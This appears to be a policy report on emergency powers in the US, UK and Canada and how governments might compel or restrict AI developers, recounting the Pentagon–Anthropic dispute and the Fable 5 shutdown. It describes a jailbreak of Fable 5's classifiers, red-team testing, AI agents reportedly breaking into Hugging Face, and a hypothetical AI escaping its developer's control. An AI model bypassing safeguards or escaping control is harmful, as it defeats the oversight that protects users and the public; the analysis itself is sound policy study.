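Congress tried to prevent misuse of emergency powers with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A Senate committee had found four emergencies still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, which made about 470 legal provisions available to the president. The Act ended the powers based on those declarations and set rules for new ones. The president must publish each declaration and identify the laws he intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it, and every six months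 each house of Congress must consider whether to end it. The Preamble points out that the Act does not define the powers a declaration unlocks. Those are scattered across other statutes, and Rosenzweig cites the Brennan Center, a policy institute, which counted 137 provisions.

As first written, the National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses but not the president's signature. The Supreme Court made that unworkable in 1983 with its ruling in *INS v. Chadha*. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives had used a statutory veto to reverse the decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The ruling undermined similar vetoes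 in many other laws.

Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. A president can then keep the emergency in place with the support of just over a third of one house. In February 2019, Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him most of the money. Both houses voted to end it, including the Senate, which his own party controlled. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds required.

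The procedure has worked when the president did not resist. Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end it himself. But a majority friendly to the president can also prevent a vote. In March 2025 House Republicans adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward the Act's timetable, so opponents of the tariffs on Canada and Mexico could not force a vote.

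Reformers want new emergencies to end within weeks unless Congress votes to continue them. The House passed this change in December 2021 as part of a larger package on presidential power, but the Senate never voted on it. In September 2024, committees in both houses approved bills with a 30-day limit, with strong support from both parties, but neither bill reached the floor before that Congress ended. The reform is meant to stop presidents from prolonging an emergency by vetoing Congress's decision to end it, but presidents can veto the reform too. Members of Congress also tend to lose interest in it when their own party holds the White House.

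### Two laws written to prevent abuse

Britain and Canada both replaced older emergency laws with statutes that make the legislature vote early. The table compares the British law with the public order part of the Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988).

| | UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Canada's Emergencies Act, public order emergency |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an emergency | An event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security | An urgent, critical and temporary situation that arises from threats to Canada's security and is serious enough to be a national emergency |
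| When ordinary law is not enough | It would be too slow, might not work well enough, or ministers cannot check in time whether it applies | It cannot deal with the situation effectively |
| Vote in the legislature | Regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them unless both Houses approve | Ministers must ask both Houses to confirm within seven sitting days, and a vote against in either ends the emergency |
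| Longest period before renewal | 30 days | 30 days |
| Inquiry afterwards | None required | Must begin within 60 days of the end and report within 360 |

Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, damage to human welfare can include disruption of money, food, energy, transport or communications. An AI-assisted attack on the banks could therefore qualify, although the Act predates concern about such attacks. Ministers must also be satisfied that new rules are necessary, urgent and proportionate to the emergency. The government calls these conditions the "triple lock", according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022).

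Once ministers have met the conditions, they can do nearly anything that an Act of Parliament could do, including confiscating property without compensation. They may not, however, introduce conscription, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

Canada's test is stricter in one respect, because the cabinet must believe "on reasonable grounds" that the conditions hold, while a British minister only has to be "satisfied" that they do. A judge can therefore ask what the Canadian cabinet's grounds were, and this difference later decided a court case.

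### Why Britain did not use its Act in the pandemic

COVID-19 met the definition of an emergency in Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which includes loss of life and human illness. Even so, the Cabinet Office confirmed in March 2022 that no government had ever used the Act's emergency powers. Ministers instead imposed England's lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and Parliament passed a new Coronavirus Act in three sitting days.

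The public health law had an urgency procedure that let ministers make rules immediately and gave Parliament 28 days, not counting long breaks, to approve them. The first national lockdown in England took legal effect on 26 March 2020, but the House of Commons did not vote on it until 4 May. By the end of the parliamentary session in spring 2021, ministers had used the urgency procedure 86 times, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021). The committee accepted that exceptional measures had been necessary. But it wrote that emergency powers are "lent, not granted", and objected that most of the new rules, including the most far-reaching, had come into force before Parliament approved them.

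The government avoided the 2004 Act, telling MPs that its use would have been open to legal challenge, presumably because other laws were available. A House of Commons committee reported that it was not convinced. A witness at a separate parliamentary hearing gave another reason, saying it would have been untenable to renew some of the necessary powers every month. Moosavian, Walker and Blick counter that ministers used the Act less than any other emergency code, even though it was the best designed for the purpose.

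The witness has a point that a law built around 30-day regulations is a poor fit for a two-year pandemic. But that does not explain why ministers did not use the Act in the first month, when it would have required a vote within about a week. Whatever their motive, they chose a looser health law over a strict emergency law. A legislature that writes a careful emergency power over AI developers should expect officials to bypass that power if they can get the result they want from an export-control letter or a procurement rule.

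### Canada's Emergencies Act in 2022

Canada's Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act, which governments had used in both world wars and in 1970, after a separatist group in Quebec kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. The old law let the cabinet detain people without trial on little more than its own proclamation. No government used the new law in its first 34 years.

In January and February 2022, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions occupied central Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on 14 February. It banned some assemblies, compelled tow-truck operators to help clear the streets, and told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. Police cleared Ottawa within a week. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151,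 and the government ended it on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating.

The order to the banks is the most instructive example for orders to AI companies. Jain (2026), in *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers*, describes how the banks received no formal list of names and relied on news reports and the internet to decide whose accounts to freeze. People whose accounts the banks froze by mistake had no procedure for getting them back. A developer told to cut off "dangerous users" of a model without further guidance would be in much the same position as the banks, and its customers would be in much the same position as the banks' customers.

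The compulsory inquiry opened in April 2022 under an Ontario appeal judge, Paul Rouleau. The Public Order Emergency Commission (2023) heard 76 witnesses, including Trudeau and seven of his ministers, and obtained about 85,000 documents. Rouleau concluded that the cabinet had met the Act's "very high threshold", but CPAC's *The Commission's Report* quotes him as saying that he did not consider the factual basis "overwhelming" and that reasonable people could disagree.

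In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that no national emergency had justified using the Act, as Bronskill (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*. Three Federal Court of Appeal judges unanimously upheld that ruling in January 2026. According to the court's summary of the decision, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the ban on assemblies also violated freedom of expression, and the order to the banks allowed unreasonable searches.

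Much of the appeal depended on how the Act defines "threats to the security of Canada." The Act borrows its definition from the law that governs the country's intelligence service, and the relevant part requires serious violence against people or property. The government argued that making a border crossing unusable was as bad as damaging it. The judges rejected this because it would turn many ordinary blockades and protests into grounds for an emergency. They also found that the police had cleared most of the blockades outside Ottawa under existing law.

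The government's evidence was also weak. Canada's intelligence service had concluded that the protests did not threaten national security as the law defines it. The cabinet could disagree, and a senior official asked for another assessment on the day of the declaration, but nobody completed one before the government acted. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), by the legal scholar Paul Daly, notes that the judges counted this against the government. Daly had assisted one challenger's lawyers, but the passages he quotes from the judgment support his account.

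On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal. The government says the lower-court judges engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" and that their reasoning "neuters" the Act, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filing deadlines up to May 2027 but no hearing date.

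The complaint about hindsight seems weak, since the appeal judges asked whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds at the time, not whether the threat turned out to be real. The worry about neutering the Act is more serious, because a definition written for spies and violent extremists may not cover other dangers. For example, an AI system that had escaped its developer's control would have no political or religious objective, and a government might have to treat it as an "accident" under the part of the Act meant for floods and epidemics.

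### Which restraints worked

Narrow statutory wording has the best record of restraining emergency powers. Governments lost over the tariffs, the deployment to Chicago and the Canadian protests because of such wording, and in the steel case the procedures Congress had already enacted weakened Truman's claim to a power of his own. In each dispute judges could compare an official's action with a text, which they find easier than deciding whether a crisis is real. But narrow wording in one statute does little if a broader statute is available, as the British experience shows.

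Court review worked best when it was fast. The steel companies got a final ruling in eight weeks, while the government still held the mills. The tariffs lasted about a year. A trade court ruled against them in May 2025, but the government went on collecting them during the appeals, and importers paid more than $100 billion. In Canada the first ruling came almost two years after the emergency had ended. That ruling may well make the next cabinet more careful, but it came too late to help people whose accounts were frozen in February 2022. A developer whose model was offline for a year during a court case could lose most of its customers even if it won.

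Automatic expiry restrains a government only if somebody else has to agree to the renewal. The one-year limit on American emergencies has failed because the president can renew an emergency by sending a notice, and it continues unless Congress acts. In Britain, emergency regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them. Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act also ended on schedule in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it. Canada's nine-day emergency fits the same pattern, though the government may have ended it because the police had already cleared Ottawa. Requiring a vote to end an emergency has worked much less well as a restraint than requiring a vote to continue one, at least in the United States, where the president can veto a vote to end it.

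A compulsory inquiry is slow and cannot cancel anything, and Rouleau's sided with the government. But it made ministers and officials testify under oath and brought out documents that the cabinet would normally have kept secret, and the courts let the challengers use that evidence. The country's most senior civil servant testified at the inquiry that the detailed threat assessment promised to the prime minister had never been provided in writing.

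## Ordering a developer to supply or adapt a model

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA), but it never issued one. In September President Trump said that the DPA and other existing laws already let the government rein in threats from AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported experts' warnings that nobody had tested such tools against frontier models. The February dispute is therefore the best available guide to how a supply order might arise and how a developer might resist it.

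### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

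In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon held that the military decides how to act within the law and cannot give a supplier a veto. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who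 would decide on future uses.

A military raid made matters worse. US forces had used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive then questioned that use. Axios reported that Amodei denied the company had raised any such concern. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic itself gave the court said the company had raised one. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use.

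### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk and stop working with it, or invoke the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's.

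Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

Both men also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while it found a replacement. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. This was close to a supply order, but neither announcement cited a law requiring Anthropic to comply. The company had already offered several times to help with a transition.

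The Pentagon formally made the designation on 3 March. It relied partly on a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. Michael described the company as "hostile" and warned that it could disable Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two courts reach different results

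Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the newer law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that one company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a suspension would involve judges in military procurement during an active conflict.

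The final rulings also differed.

| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Judge Lin, 27 August: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so that it does not work |
| Anthropic's motives | Relevant, and nothing suggested it would covertly sabotage Claude | Irrelevant, even if its intentions were noble |
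| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Required before the designation | Allowed afterwards because the matter was urgent |

The different definitions explain much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Their views of why the Pentagon acted are harder to reconcile. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's attacks on the company's "arrogance" and politics, and on Michael's complaint that it had become hostile "through the press", while the appeals court saw the company as a supplier that had refused an essential term.

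The judges also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a later version. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court, accepted that concern because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military does need updates, but the same risk exists with every developer, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

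On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it, and Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026), but Lin's ruling blocks the wider federal ban.

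### Indispensable and a risk

Many critics objected that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other. A DPA order would have implied that Claude was essential to the country, while the designation implied that it was too dangerous to use. Lin made this point in her ruling, and added that officials were discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company while the Pentagon defended the designation in court. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the designation "plain old bullying". Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon would keep using the supposedly dangerous product for six months.

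The two positions can be consistent. A military that depends on one supplier is vulnerable if that supplier might refuse a mission, especially if the product is very useful. Axios reported that Claude was then the only model in the Pentagon's classified systems. An official told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now".

But a second supplier would have reduced that dependence without a ban on Anthropic's unrelated business with contractors. Michael's friendly email also makes it hard to believe he thought the company was a saboteur. So the criticism is persuasive about the Pentagon's behavior, even though a supplier can be both essential and unreliable.

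Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, wrote that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. With that much at stake, a designation can put more pressure on a developer than a DPA order, and it lacks the DPA's rules on when a firm may refuse and the DPA's protection from customers' lawsuits.

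### What the DPA would let the government demand

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the meeting, argues that the answer depends on exactly what the government orders. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but his article gives arguments for both sides.

The government's case is strongest when it wants quicker access to a model the developer already sells. It would move to the front of the queue for Anthropic's API and get the same service as other customers. Officials already use priority orders for software and IT services, and a hosted model seems no different. A developer that offers a model only to a few selected partners has a slightly better argument that it has no general product to sell, though that argument weakens with each partner it adds.

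An order to drop the usage policy is harder to classify. The government could argue that it wants the same model, with the same weights, on different contract terms. Lin's findings support this argument, because the policy was only a contractual promise. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them.

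The refusal rules do not settle whether Anthropic could reject such an order. Anthropic could say that the Pentagon would not meet its regular terms of sale, since the two limits had been in its terms for the Pentagon from the start and its commercial terms were stricter. The government could answer that a limit on use amounts to an objection to how it will use the product, which is not a ground for refusal. A developer has a stronger claim that its limits are ordinary terms of sale if it applies them to every customer, and it would lose most of that advantage if it waived them for one favoured buyer.

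The government could also rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government, though he quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk". But allocation normally means deciding who gets a scarce good, as when officials divided aluminium and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War. Using the power to rewrite a software licence would stretch it considerably, and presidents have used it so little since the war that courts have few precedents to follow.

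An order to switch off a developer's filters raises the same question. The version of Claude made for national security customers has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block them, so Anthropic would struggle to argue that it does not supply models without blocking filters. A developer that has never sold an unfiltered version could make that argument more easily. Filters and trained refusals can also matter in a civil emergency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

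An order to retrain the model is the hardest to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product. The regulations make an exception for items a firm does not supply, which would help the developer unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise. But the Act has no such exception, and its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Some agencies have concluded that they can require firms to accept orders for products the firms do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, disagrees. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

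Judges would probably share some of Baker's doubts, especially judges who apply the major questions doctrine, as three justices did in the tariff case. Rozenshtein also compares retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to compel Apple because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law on court orders, whereas the DPA expressly allows some compulsion, so the government would have a stronger case than the FBI did, though it could still lose.

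Retraining is also unlikely to produce a usable model in the first days of a crisis, when the case for skipping ordinary procedure is strongest. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like conventional software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test before operational use. A new statute should therefore leave retraining out of its emergency powers. It should also specify whether officials may override a usage policy or turn off a filter, so that nobody has to argue over what counts as a product during an attack.

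### Free speech, property and the pressure to comply

If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove its refusals might violate the First Amendment by making the developer express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions by social media companies about what to show users are protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that principle extends to algorithms, and no court has settled whether it covers training. The objection is much weaker against an order to provide an account for using an existing model, because the developer would not have to change what the model says.

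Retaliation is a separate First Amendment claim, and the one Anthropic won before Judge Lin. It depends on why officials acted, so it could defeat an order that the DPA would otherwise allow. If an official denounces a company's politics and then sends it an order, the company can use the official's statements as evidence of retaliation.

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. It does not usually prevent the taking, so a developer that relied on it would have to hand over the model and then sue for money. The claim would be strongest if the government took the model's weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the clause, and there is a good argument that weights kept secret qualify. A developer that receives its usual price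 for access to a hosted model would have little further compensation to claim.

Losses from dropping a usage policy are harder to recover. Customers or staff might leave because the company's model had guided a weapon, and courts rarely compensate a business for lost goodwill. The Supreme Court made an exception in 1949 for the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, whose plant the Army had taken over during the Second World War. The laundry had no other way to serve its customers and lost them while the Army used the plant. A developer that could still serve its other customers would find it hard to rely on that case.

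Disobeying a valid order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. Many companies would settle before then. As he notes, Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. The company did not change its behaviour, but Rozenshtein reports that other leading developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Legal uncertainty favours officials in private negotiations, which is another reason to write down the limits on their powers.

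### Compelling information

The government has already used the DPA to make AI developers provide information. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies developing the largest models to report on their training, weight security, and safety-test results. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, more than any model was known to have used at the time. In January 2024 the administration was preparing to collect the first safety-test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

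Biden's order used only the DPA's information power in Title VII, but Republicans still called it overreach. Their best argument was that Congress gave presidents this power to administer the Act and study the industries that support national defence. Biden used it to create a continuing duty for a new technology without a vote in Congress or any particular emergency. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

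The order placed a modest burden on developers. A developer that reports a test result does not have to change its model or give anyone else access to it. The government learns which companies have models that could help in a crisis or cause one, which it needs to know before it can sensibly order anything else. The objection about legal authority is stronger than the one about burden, but Congress could resolve the legal question by enacting a reporting duty for large models separately from the DPA.

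Revoking the order did not remove the underlying power, so an administration could still demand information from a developer after an incident if it could connect the demand to the DPA's purposes. It is unclear whether the power to inspect property would let government staff run their own tests on a model.

### When compelled supply would be justified

Suppose attackers are shutting down water utilities across several states through a software flaw that nobody has identified. One developer has a model that is much better at finding such flaws than anything on sale, but has released it only to a small group of companies. The utilities ask for access, and the developer says its lawyers need three weeks to agree terms. The government could easily defend an order requiring the developer to open accounts for the national cyber-defence agency and the affected utilities, because the harm is happening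 now, no other model is as good, and the developer can comply in hours.

The order should still name the recipients, restrict them to defensive work and end their access when the attack is over. The developer should keep the weights on its own servers, since the utilities only need to use the model. The developer should also receive its normal price and protection from liability if a utility misuses the model. If filters block legitimate defensive work, the developer could relax them for the named accounts and keep records of what those users do.

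The Pentagon's demand in February was much harder to justify as an emergency measure. The two sides had been negotiating for months, and no particular operation depended on the two prohibited uses. Hegseth himself said he had other vendors to choose from. The government's best answer was that a model might fail during combat, which Katsas called "deeply sobering". That risk is a good reason to agree on terms before a war or to buy a different model, but it does not show that the Pentagon needed unrestricted use of Claude by Friday evening.

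Access for government testers after a serious incident is even easier to justify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators would have wanted the same version of the model, its instructions and the records of what it did. The developer is a poor choice to investigate alone because the findings might lead to lawsuits or a shutdown. A power to make the developer preserve that evidence and let testers run the model would impose a small burden, particularly if the testers worked on the developer's own systems. They would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and their access should cover only what they need to explain the incident.

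### What voluntary agreements can do

Developers already give the government much of this access voluntarily. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after their release. In 2025, CAISI found flaws that could let an attacker take control of the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

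Cooperation of this kind gives the company's engineers a reason to help the testers find problems, which an order does not. It can also continue during a bitter dispute. In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to provide Mythos, a frontier model, for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, then gave government partners early access while it was fighting the government in court. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos.

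The drawback of relying on voluntary agreements is that a developer can decline, choose which agencies or businesses get access, or end an agreement once the results become embarrassing. A testing agreement also does not oblige a company to help a water utility under attack. Consent is less voluntary when officials can threaten a designation, as they did in February.

A statute can require officials to seek a developer's voluntary cooperation first without letting the developer delay indefinitely. The older procurement law requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures before it excludes a supplier, and to explain to Congress why they would not work. Lin found that Hegseth's determination contained only stock phrases, and that six letters to congressional committees were identical and did not discuss alternatives. An emergency law could instead require officials to send the developer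 a written request, wait for a fixed period and attach the reply to any order they issue. During a cyberattack, that period might be six hours, the shortest response time the DPA regulations allow.

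## Ordering a developer to withdraw a model

The Pentagon never issued the supply order it threatened in February, but in June the Commerce Department restricted access to two models under export control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to the models, but in practice it shut them off worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

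### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually not get anything dangerous.

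Outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had helped test these safeguards before the release by trying to break them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of such testing, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection.

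Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable that week. They found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

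On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models down. Anthropic had done neither by 5:21 p.m., when it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties, gave no reason and set no end date. Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone to be sure of complying.

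A ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept Fable online for all Americans, including criminals who knew the technique. Officials had asked for a complete shutdown a few hours earlier and may well have expected the licence rule to cause one.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on 13 June, which was his own account rather than an official finding. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, in which he wrote that he was setting out what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

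| Disputed point | Sacks and other officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spoke to the company for hours, starting early on Friday | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes and no details |
| What the jailbreak did | Opened up Mythos's cyber abilities, enough to operate a cyber weapon | Found minor software flaws that other public models could also find |
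| The company's response | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Executives explained that the technique was simple and exposed no flaw in the safeguards |
| Link to earlier disputes | None | The order was probably a misunderstanding |

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask.

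Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and showed Moussouris the report, so neither is independent evidence. The government has offered little to rebut them. Perez wrote in October that the government had disclosed no specific national-security finding.

Officials may also have had reasons largely unrelated to Amazon's discovery. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Some news accounts named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

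According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor was told that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. An export control makes much more sense if the real concern was foreign access. That concern would also explain why the order covered Mythos, whose users did not need a jailbreak to get its cyber abilities. But Lutnick did not give this explanation.

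Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which technical tests he had relied on, whether his department had evaluated other models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. A company that received such an order would need those answers to know what it had to fix.

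### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. Later that week the two sides were reportedly working on a way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is.

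On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, and notes that he did not mention Fable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos came back first even though it was the more dangerous version, presumably because officials could approve its users one by one.

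Lutnick credited "significant progress" in addressing the risks, according to Fortune (2026), but did not specify a test that Anthropic had passed. Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the case for the shutdown looks weaker. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which makes the product less useful.

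Besides a fix, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing capacity for government research. Some of this builds on testing the company already did, and much of it may be good policy. But Anthropic negotiated while its best product was offline, so nobody can tell which promises it would otherwise have made. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

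### Is using a model an export?

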